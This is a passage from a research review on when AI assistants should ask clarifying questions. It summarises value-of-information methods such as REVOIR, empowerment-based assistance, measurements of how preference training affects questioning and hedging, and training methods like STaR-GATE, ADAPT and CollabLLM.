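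This is a fair reason not to label single steps, but people could compare or score whole games instead. If those scores reflect the true goal, they define the same best policy as the assistance game, so a reward model trained on them would have been the most informative comparison. The study shows that optimising for a hidden goal works better than imitating a helper, but not that it works better than learning from preference labels.

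### Calculating what a question is worth

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let their assistant talk. Their method, REVOIR (short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), involves no training. A program carries out the calculation from the theory and calls on an ordinary language model for each quantity it needs. When a user asks an ambiguous question, it works like this:

1. The model lists five things the user might have meant and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the ratings into probabilities. If the folder request had two readings rated 6 and 4, they would get 0.6 and 0.4.
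2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each intent. The average of these ratings, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now, less a deduction if the answer is too long.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each one it plays the user five times, once with each intent, and writes the reply that such a user would give.
4. After each imagined reply, the program recalculates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and values it as in step 2. The average over the replies, less a deduction for words that the user must read and write beyond a set allowance, is the value of asking.
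5. If the best question is worth more than acting, the assistant asks it, waits for the real reply and starts again. Otherwise it gives its answer.

The program can give up too early because it looks only one step ahead. In step 4, the value of a question is calculated as if the program will act as soon as the reply arrives. Suppose a user wants one of four files deleted, each equally likely. The right deletion is worth 10 points, a wrong one −20, and each yes-or-no question takes off 1. One question narrows the choice to two files, but a guess between those is worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average, so the program would still do nothing and would have lost a point by asking. Two questions identify the file and are worth 10 − 2 = 8, but the one-step calculation doesn't include the second question.

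The first test used CondAmbigQA, the set of ambiguous questions. One question is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. A second language model, given the intended meaning, played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked an average of 1.9 questions at the tightest word allowance and 5.6 at the loosest, so it adjusted to the user's time as the theory predicts. Its scores ranged only from 0.54 to 0.55, but the whole scale was narrow, from 0.49 for answering without asking to 0.62 for a model that was shown the right answer and reworded it. The main rival, ReAct, is a common method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action. It scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions. Running ReAct twenty times and taking a vote scored 0.56, above any setting of REVOIR,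 but required 5.6 questions and over three times as much text to process. REVOIR's main benefit on this model was therefore asking fewer questions. With two larger models, it was also more accurate than every version of ReAct.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a variant of REVOIR that, like the household robot that asks about house paint, chooses questions for the information they provide, whether or not it would improve the answer. They count *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand and colleagues, 2025) among the earlier work that relies on this measure. At the loosest allowance, the variant asked nine questions and still scored only 0.54.

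### Corrections, reasoning and answers that cover everything

In a second version of the CondAmbigQA test, the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it. REVOIR then adds a term to the value of acting, equal to the estimated chance of a correction multiplied by what the assistant could achieve after it. It estimates that chance as 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent. In the folder example, this gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which equals the chance that deleting the drafts is a mistake.

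With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's questions fell by about half, from 1.9 to 1.0 at the tightest allowance and from 5.6 to 2.6 at the loosest. The total number of questions and corrections also fell at every allowance except the tightest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. ReAct asked more than before, although its prompt explained that the user would correct mistakes. However, REVOIR doesn't determine whether a correction is possible, so the researchers have to switch the extra term on or off. If a developer left it on for an assistant that permanently deletes files, the assistant would act rashly even though its calculation was sound.

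The researchers then tested whether more reasoning would have the same effect. They ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini, which can reason before it replies, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than consider whether they need to know more. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who expects better reasoning to bring good judgement about asking, although the models tested were small.

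In one result that went against REVOIR, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite outscored every method that asked questions by answering directly after some reasoning. When asked an ambiguous question about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four productions. The scoring did not penalise length, so an answer that covered every meaning was close to ideal and a question could add almost nothing. This is consistent with the theory, because information has no value when one action serves every intent. Covering every meaning works for trivia, but not when the possible intents require incompatible actions, such as deleting only the drafts or deleting everything from last year.

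The use of simulated users is a larger limitation. Human annotators read 89 of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user in 72 about whether the final answer was satisfactory. Most of the disagreement was over rejections, as the annotators would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. The researchers also tested an inattentive simulated user, a fifth of whose replies were like "just go with your best guess". REVOIR kept its advantage even though its model of the user didn't include such replies. This suggests that REVOIR can tolerate one kind of error in its model of the user, but the experiment didn't test users who misunderstand the question or change their minds.

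### Questions about breakfast

ADAPT is a test in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a text-based simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the methods it was compared with could ask questions while cooking.

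| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

The examples in the table are other users' preference profiles, which the language model reads when guessing the current user's preferences. With these examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with at most 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. REVOIR used the same language model as the competing methods, Llama-3.1-70B, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the figures for those methods from the paper that introduced ADAPT rather than rerunning them.

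Much of this is due to how REVOIR represents its belief. The figures above come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version keeps six complete profiles and a probability for each. Ten yes-or-no preferences allow 1,024 possible profiles, so six are unlikely to include the right one. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, even though it used the same rule for deciding when to ask. A correct rule helps little when the list of things the user might want is poor, much as the theory of missing features would suggest.

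REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that a third would achieve almost nothing, not to spare the user. The penalty for a question in ADAPT was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. REVOIR's estimate of the third question's value may have been too low because it came from a one-step calculation.

REVOIR and AssistanceZero support the theory in different ways. In AssistanceZero, training on the objective produced the behaviour. In REVOIR, a program outside the language model applies the objective, and the model's own asking habits don't change. REVOIR shows that asking follows when something performs the calculation, but when the same models decide for themselves whether to ask, they don't act as if they had performed it.

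### How well a pair can do over many rounds

A user and an assistant may work together for years. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove what such a pair can guarantee over T rounds, when in each round the human observes something about the world that the assistant can infer only from her actions. Roughly, with their algorithms the pair's total reward is at least

(1 − 1/e) · (reward of the best pair of policies) − c · T^(3/4)

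where 1 − 1/e is about 63% and c is a constant that doesn't depend on T. If c were 1 and each round were worth at most 1 point, the second term would be 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, or a tenth of a point per round. It shrinks slowly, since halving the loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players can also consult the same string of random numbers, the term falls to the order of T^(1/2). With the same constant, that is 100 points over 10,000 rounds.

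The 63% is harder to improve. The paper proves that, under the usual assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game. Particular games may be much easier than this worst case. The assistant can use any learning algorithm whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice goes to zero, but the human also has to follow an algorithm from the paper. Office workers with messy folders will not do this, so the guarantee is best read as showing what two cooperative programs could achieve.

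### Helping without working out the goal

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* maximises the person's empowerment. The paper measures this as the mutual information between her current action and the states that follow:

I(action; future state | current state)

Suppose a person at a junction is equally likely to go left or right. If the paths lead to different places, her later position reveals which way she went, and the mutual information between her choice and that position is 1 bit. If an obstacle makes her end up in the same place either way, it is 0 bits. An assistant that optimises for high mutual information will therefore clear the obstacle without knowing where she was going. The measure uses her actual behaviour, so opening up options she never takes does not increase it.

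The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment is a lower bound on the average reward of a noisily rational person. The proof assumes that she could eventually reach every state and that her goals are spread evenly over all of them. The second assumption is strong. A user who asks for help with a folder is much more likely to want it tidy than filled with random characters, and an assistant that treats these goals as equally likely ignores most of what it knows about people.

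In Overcooked, with a simulated person who imitated real players, the scores were:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The middle column shows an assistant that infers a reward function from the person's behaviour and then pursues it. In the cramped kitchen it did much worse than an assistant that moved at random, which is consistent with the warnings about inferring first and then acting on the result. But this was only one inference method, and the assistant had no way to ask the person questions.

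In one game the empowerment assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It deferred to the person without any belief about what they wanted. The paper notes that an assistant that protects people's options could get in the way, because people often choose to have fewer. Having a child, for example, limits where they can go on holiday.

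## Measurements of language models trained on preferences

Language models are poor at judging when to ask a question. Preference labels could be one reason, since in theory they favour the most likely guess over a question. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after preference training. Comparing different models, or a model with people, can show that models rarely ask but cannot explain why.

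### Counting clarifying questions

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three things that speakers do to make sure they understand each other. A *clarifying question* checks what the other person meant, as when a teacher asks a student who leads her class whether that is like being head girl. A *follow-up question* asks for more about something already understood, and an *acknowledgement*, such as "I see", signals understanding. If a question sounds odd with "OK" in front, as in "OK, do you mean the drafts?", it is probably a clarifying question rather than a follow-up.

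The researchers took 100 written conversations from each of three collections. They gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to each reply by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, and had it write the next message in the same role. GPT-4 then classified the messages, with good accuracy against the researchers' own labels.

| Conversations | Clarifying, people | Clarifying, GPT-3.5 | Follow-up, people | Follow-up, GPT-3.5 |
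|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Charity appeals | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

A model could match the human rate and still ask at the wrong moments. The researchers therefore also measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

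If a person and a model each ask a clarifying question in a random 3% of messages, they will make the same choice about 94% of the time, because both usually don't ask. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and would be 0. For clarifying questions in the English lessons, the kappa between GPT-3.5 and the teachers was 0.004. Two human counsellors who independently continued the same emotional-support conversations had a kappa of 0.48, although this is based on only four clarifying messages.

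Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary raised its follow-up rate in the emotional-support conversations from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate. It also began to ask clarifying questions, in 1.2% of messages, but its agreement with people on when to ask them was slightly worse than chance. Making a model ask more often seems to be much easier than making it ask at the right time.

### The same model before and after

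The comparison with people doesn't show what preference training did, so Shaikh and colleagues also tested models at successive stages of training. One set consisted of versions of Llama 7B, a small open model. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, some versions went through reinforcement learning with PPO. Others went through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the language model to favour the preferred responses without fitting a separate reward model. The preference data came from people. These are the results for emotional support:

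| Version of Llama 7B | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions | Kappa for clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.14 |
| After SFT | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| After SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% | 0.05 |
| After SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% | 0.07 |

Preference training reduced follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter. The number of clarifying questions fell slightly after DPO and rose 15% after PPO. The paper reports that the rate of all three acts fell by an average of 7% after PPO, but that average includes the rise in clarifying questions. The model's agreement with people about when to clarify also fell.

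Even that result is based on few cases. Each model generated about 1,100 messages, so the three fine-tuned versions produced roughly 25, 23 and 28 clarifying questions. Kappa could change considerably if a few of those questions had appeared in different places.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained another small model, Mistral 7B, themselves and tested it at ten points during DPO. Its agreement with people declined over DPO for all three acts, after showing no trend during SFT. The correlation for clarifying questions was −0.78, but the ten points come from a single training run, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The model's follow-up rate fell from 20% to 16%. Its clarifying rate went from 0.5% to 0.9%, which is well within the margin of error.

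The labels used for Mistral are a likely reason for the drop in follow-ups. In UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model rather than by people, 13.8% of the preferred responses contain a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. These percentages count every question mark, including those in polite offers of further help, so they don't show how responses were labelled when they asked a question that would have changed the answer.

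These before-and-after comparisons are the best evidence of what preference training causes. The models rarely asked clarifying questions to begin with, and preference training made them less inquisitive and probably worse at choosing when to clarify. This is a narrower claim than the usual one, which is that preference training turns models that often ask clarifying questions into models that rarely do.

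### Conversations with real users

The emotional-support conversations came from paid volunteers, and the models were playing a role. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed logs of people using chatbots for their own purposes. The logs came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The paper compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

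Their headline figure is that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. This compares chatbots, which clarified in 2% of their messages, with their users, who clarified in 6%. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so the chatbots asked as often as these human assistants, although the tasks in the collections differ enough to make direct comparison difficult.

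The gap is clearer for follow-up questions. Users of the chatbots asked about 16 times as many as the chatbots did, whereas in MultiWOZ the user asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistant. Human assistants presumably use follow-ups to settle much of what the user wants before any misunderstanding arises. The chatbots instead gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

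Users then had to correct the chatbot or reword their earlier requests. Such messages made up about 23% of what users wrote to the chatbot, compared with about 7% of what they wrote to a human assistant. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages showed signs of a failed exchange, but after one such message, the next had a 30% chance of showing them too.

The researchers built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening requests, from these logs. They trained a model to predict from a request alone whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up, and kept the requests it predicted correctly and with the most confidence. A chatbot scores a point if it asks the appropriate kind of question when the user later had to do one of these things, or if it doesn't ask when the user didn't. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several others averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice.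 They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of those that needed one.

That 2% probably overstates the problem. The benchmark counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, but a list of common causes might serve that user better than a question. It also gives no credit for an answer that covers several meanings. However, some of its other requests are pieces of code with no instruction, and a chatbot that answers those has to invent the task.

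Neither the logs nor RIFTS shows that preference training is the cause. All the chatbots had received several kinds of training, and Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues mention that even models without instruction training tend to follow instructions, probably because the text they learned from contains many examples of this.

### How labels and reward models treat doubt

An assistant can also reveal uncertainty by hedging its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 before and after RLHF to find where overconfident wording comes from. The base models used expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", more often than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. An intermediate version of GPT-3, with supervised fine-tuning alone, still favoured doubt. This points to RLHF as the source, though OpenAI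 could have changed other things between versions. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF because it combines them.

They then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each paired with only the opening of a response, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores mean a plain opening should beat a doubtful one 99.7% of the time. Because the openings contained no answer, the test measures how the reward model scores wording, but not how it weighs wording against correctness.

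The labels behind this reward model show a much weaker preference. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.5% of the chosen texts and 5.0% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The raters therefore somewhat disliked expressions of doubt, did not favour expressions of certainty, and liked plain statements best. But plain statements also sound confident to users. In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on answers marked as certain, and on answers that expressed doubt about 10% of the time.

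To isolate the effect of stated confidence, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a high confidence score to one copy of a response and a low score to another, then had reward models compare them. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even when the original labels had rejected the response. Since nothing else differed, the stated confidence must have caused the preference.

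Leng and colleagues also asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference training. Models that had used a range of ratings beforehand mostly gave high ones afterwards. Higher ratings can be justified if training also improves the answers. The usual way to check is *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Leng and colleagues report worse calibration after ordinary PPO, but for Llama 3 8B the error fell in 9 of their 12 comparisons. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

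Their stronger causal result comes from changing the reward model. They ran PPO twice on the same prompts, once with an ordinary reward model and once with one adjusted to favour high confidence only for preferred responses. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, training with the adjusted reward model gave lower calibration error on all six test sets. A reward model's bias can therefore affect how much confidence a language model learns to express.

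Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. A sensible reward model that knows the subject should rank the possible responses like this:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

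All five preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. Their accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when it was hedged and the wrong answer was not.

Fein and colleagues then identified the direction in each network's internal activity that separated hedged from direct wording, and removed it. Afterwards the reward models scored direct wording higher on questions they got right and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The reward models evidently held some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general bias against hedging had masked it. The study did not train any language models on these scores, so it does not show how much of this bias a trained assistant would pick up.

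All three studies varied the wording of an answer, and a reward model that gives "I'm not sure" a low score might still give "Which files do you mean?" a high one. The results make a bias against clarifying questions more plausible, but they don't measure it.

### Current models on ambiguous requests

Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's assistants behave. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when given the questions to answer, they nearly always answered without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. All the models asked less when also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

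The models recognise ambiguity more often than they ask about it, but the gap is smaller than it looks. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was a tendency to answer yes. The set-up also told them to answer the question, and nobody was there to reply to a clarifying question. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that raters find helpful and so teaches models to hide uncertainty. They didn't test this by comparing stages of training, and the models they studied, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer recent.

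Coding is a better test because a program built on a wrong assumption fails visibly. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gives models programming tasks with missing requirements and measures whether they ask about those requirements, and how early. Every model tested scored low. Letting models think before replying improved their code but did not reliably improve their questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found much the same when they increased reasoning effort.

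A fair test also has to penalise needless questions. *CONTRA* (2026) evaluates coding agents built on newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It uses 419 of these incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, and counts how often an agent asks about a complete task. One of its comparison methods, ClarifyGPT, applies something close to the value-of-information rule. It writes several programs for the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and uses differences in the outputs to decide what to ask. Suppose a user wants duplicates removed from a list of customers but doesn't say which copy to keep. Programs that keep the first copy will produce different lists from programs that keep the last, so the method can ask which copy the user wants. If every reading of the request leads to the same output, there is no need to ask.

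*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed information from a well-known set of software repair tasks and let agents ask a user about it. Interacting with the user improved performance by up to 74% compared with working alone.

But asking more does not always help. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses a simulated user to compare models' default behaviour with a strategy that favours clarifying questions. On one set of ambiguous questions, the strategy cut the average number of wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28. It also more than doubled the length of the conversations, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. The models asked an average of 1.8 repeated questions and 0.9 irrelevant ones. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Like GPT-3.5 in the emotional-support conversations, the models lacked judgement about what to ask and when.

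*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) provides some evidence of better judgement in a task where one person tells another which piece to place. When models took the second role, nearly all their questions named the piece they might be confusing with another, and fewer than 1% of their responses were vague hedges. With images, all three models tested also asked more questions when the probabilities they had given for the possible pieces were more spread out, as an agent that weighed its own doubt would. The signal was too weak to trigger questions reliably, but these models were doing more than reacting to vague words.

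Models respond much less to the stakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on maths, medical and science questions, telling them the penalty for a wrong answer and allowing them to abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 25 and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 96%. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is 99%. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and as the penalty rose they soon scored worse than if they had never answered. Abstaining and asking are different, but both require a model to weigh its uncertainty against the harm of a mistake.

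None of these tests of newer models compares the same model before and after preference training, so they can't show that preference labels caused the behaviour. Many recent models have also been trained on tasks with checkable answers, typically with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so this training would teach a model to guess even if no rater had disliked a clarifying question.

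## Experiments that train language models to ask

Experiments that train language models to ask clarifying questions show different things depending on what the training rewarded. If the training rewarded asking, the experiment is a case of explicit transfer, and shows only that a model can learn to ask when taught. If the reward depended only on the outcome of the user's request, and the model began to ask anyway, then the objective produced the asking. Most published experiments combine the two kinds of reward.

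### Copying questions that people wrote

*Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) was inspired by assistance games but used imitation for training. The researchers started with AmbigQA, a set of vague trivia questions paired with the clear questions each might mean. Labellers wrote a clarifying question for each of 611 vague questions, then replied to it once for every clear question the user could have meant, which produced 1,771 short dialogues. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these dialogues and on 12,311 clear questions with direct answers. They compared it with a copy of GPT-3 trained only to answer directly. Another copy simulated the user in the tests.

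The model that could ask gave exactly the right answer to 16.1% of vague questions, compared with 14.0% for the baseline. On clear questions, both scored about 24%. When the model that could ask had to answer vague questions directly, its score fell to 13.4%, so the gain came from asking.

The model asked at most one question per dialogue. It asked about 1.2% of clear questions but failed to ask about 44.6% of vague ones. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too many direct answers, so they trained another model with 611 direct answers instead of 12,311. That model failed to ask about 7.1% of vague questions, but it asked about 12.2% of clear ones.

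The rebalanced model asked more readily because a larger share of its training examples contained questions. The users and the value of a right answer were the same for both models, so an agent that calculated the value of information would have had no reason to change its behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this dependence on the mix of examples a significant limitation, since a developer would not usually know the right balance. The rebalanced model also gave worse answers overall, presumably because it was trained on so few examples of answers.

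This is the simplest form of explicit transfer. According to the paper, the same method could teach any pattern of interaction. This generality is convenient for developers, but it also means that the method's success is not evidence for the claim about objectives.

### Labels that wait for the reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models rarely ask because raters judge each message before the user has replied. They designed labels that depend on what happens afterwards, and tried them on AmbigQA and a related set of trivia questions. For each trivia question, the labelling works like this:

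1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Several simulated users, each wanting a different answer, reply to every clarifying question.
3. The model gives each user an answer based on that reply.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users who wanted that answer.
5. The label favours whichever option has the higher score, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

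In the messy folder example, guessing would score 0.6 if six in ten simulated users wanted only the drafts deleted. Asking would score 1 if the answers let the assistant act correctly for every user, so the label would favour asking. When individual raters labelled the same options, the guess won because each rater compared them according to her own intent. This method averages the scores over users before comparing the options, so an ordinary pairwise label can reflect the benefit of asking.

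The labels still contain no information about the stakes. A wrong answer scores 0 however much harm it does, and asking doesn't lower the score. Asking would still score highest even if 99 users in 100 wanted the drafts deleted, whereas an assistant that followed the original points would stop asking once 93% did.

Zhang and colleagues compared their labels with those from Starling, a reward model fitted to 3.8 million preferences between single responses. They trained one set of models to ask a question every time, then used one kind of label or the other to improve the questions. The F1 scores below measure the overlap between the answers a model gave and the answers users wanted.

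| Base model | Answers directly | Learned to ask from examples | Then standard labels | Then later-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Later-turn labels beat standard ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Every model in the last three columns always asks exactly one question, so the comparison only tests which question to ask, not whether to ask.

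In a separate experiment, the models could choose whether to ask. After learning from examples, the Llama 2 model asked for clarification on about 12% of questions. Training on later-turn labels raised this to 56%, and raised the other two models' rates from about 40% to about 60%. The examples had already shown the models how to ask, but the labels that increased asking depended only on results, and ties counted against asking. This is fairly good evidence that preference labels based on outcomes can teach models to ask more often.

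The models were less good at choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 model scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers had it ask at random, about as often. Its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choice. Some of these mismatches may be sensible, because the model had learned not to ask about ambiguous questions when it couldn't use the reply.

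Asking clarifying questions also helped when the original question was unambiguous. With later-turn labels, the Llama 2 model that always asked scored 38.3 on these questions, while the one that answered directly scored 25.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users knew the answers, and their replies could contain hints even though the researchers rejected any that stated the answer outright. People who ask trivia questions usually don't know the answer, so some of this gain might disappear with real users.

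### Better questions without a choice about asking

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) used no preference labels in *STaR-GATE*. They wrote descriptions of 110 invented people, such as the owner of a struggling bistro in Brooklyn, and collected 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. Given a person's description and a request, GPT-4 wrote an ideal reply. A small model, Mistral 7B, couldn't see the description, so it had to question a simulated version of the person.

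The model held ten conversations for each pairing of a request and a person. The researchers kept the conversation that gave the highest value of

log p(ideal reply | request, conversation)

where p is the probability that the original model assigns to the ideal reply. They then fine-tuned the model on the conversations they had kept, and repeated the process. A question survives this selection if the person's response makes the ideal reply easier to predict.

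The researchers decided beforehand that about a third of the conversations would have one question, a third two and a third three. Training therefore neither rewarded nor penalised asking, and the model could not learn when to answer straight away.

After two rounds of training, the new model wrote replies that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Both models had asked questions before replying. To separate the effect of better questions from that of better replies, Andukuri and colleagues had the new model ask the questions and the original model write the replies. The win rate of these replies peaked at 57% and later fell back to 50%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning to use what people said, and less of it from the questions.

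Two variations went wrong. When the researchers trained the model only on questions, it forgot how to answer and kept asking. When they trained it to reproduce GPT-4's ideal replies, it began to invent details about people. Those replies contained facts that the conversation had never revealed, so reproducing them taught the model to guess at what it couldn't see.

### Questions in the middle of a task

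The breakfast test on which REVOIR did well came with a training method of its own. Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, call it Reflection-DPO. A "teacher" model knows the user's preferences and a "student" model doesn't, and both are copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The student makes breakfast in the simulated kitchen, and at each step the teacher indicates what it would have done instead. If the teacher would have added almonds to the cereal, the student has to suggest a question that might have led it to do the same, such as one about toppings. The program then calculates

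usefulness = P(teacher's action | history, question) − P(teacher's action | history)

using the student's own probabilities. If the result is above a threshold, the question becomes the preferred action in a training pair and the student's original action becomes the rejected one. Otherwise the teacher's action is usually preferred. DPO then trains the student on these pairs.

The researchers collected 192 attempts with 12 invented users, which gave about 5,000 training examples. About 37% of them favoured a question. These are the results for four users who were not in the training data:

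| Training | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Same examples, by imitation instead of DPO | 34.9% | 2.9 |
| Teacher's actions only, without questions | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Imitating the most successful attempts | 33.5% | 2.0 |

The model that learned only from the teacher's actions did much worse than one that never asks. The teacher never needs to ask, so the student learned to act confidently on information it didn't have. Mistral showed the same fault when it learned from GPT-4's ideal replies.

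Reflection-DPO rewards asking itself, since its training pairs mark questions as the preferred action. But the program marks a question as preferred only when it makes the right action more likely, so the model learns when to ask from a rough measure of how useful the question is. That measure doesn't include how much the user cares, so it would rate a question about toppings as highly as one about an allergy if both changed the student's probabilities by the same amount.

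The last row of the table comes closer to testing whether a model learns to ask when it is trained on results alone. Patel and colleagues ranked the untrained model's attempts by how many preferences they satisfied, then fine-tuned the model to imitate the top third. Questions could influence the selection only through their effect on the breakfast, and the trained model asked slightly fewer than before. The untrained model asked only about two questions per attempt, so even its best attempts probably contained few examples of thorough questioning. The training set was also less than a third the size of the one for Reflection-DPO, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, the result resembles that of the building game, where a standard algorithm trained on correctly scored results never learned to help.

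### Rewarding the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, brought the later conversation into the reward itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to help with documents, programs and maths problems. GPT-4o-mini played a user who knew the goal but had instructions to begin with vague requests and to make occasional mistakes. For each possible response, the researchers simulated up to two more turns of conversation, three times over, and averaged the results of

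reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The reward fell by λ for each token, or piece of a word, that the user had to read or write. For programs, λ was 0.0005, so a question and reply totalling 30 tokens reduced the reward by 0.015, while a 600-token program based on a wrong assumption reduced it by 0.3. This is a sensible way to account for the user's time, because a short question takes up much less of it than a long, incorrect program.

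In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks which word-splitting tool the user prefers and how the function should handle errors. A judge that rated only the immediate response's helpfulness preferred the program. Both responses scored zero on task success alone, because the program was wrong and the question wasn't a program. When the reward included two further turns, the question scored much higher.

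The table compares the trained model with the original one and with the original one under instructions to ask clarifying questions.

| Task | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the user's target) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The trained model's conversations were also shorter. For maths, they fell from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. The paper scores how interactive the conversations were but does not report the number of questions for these tasks.

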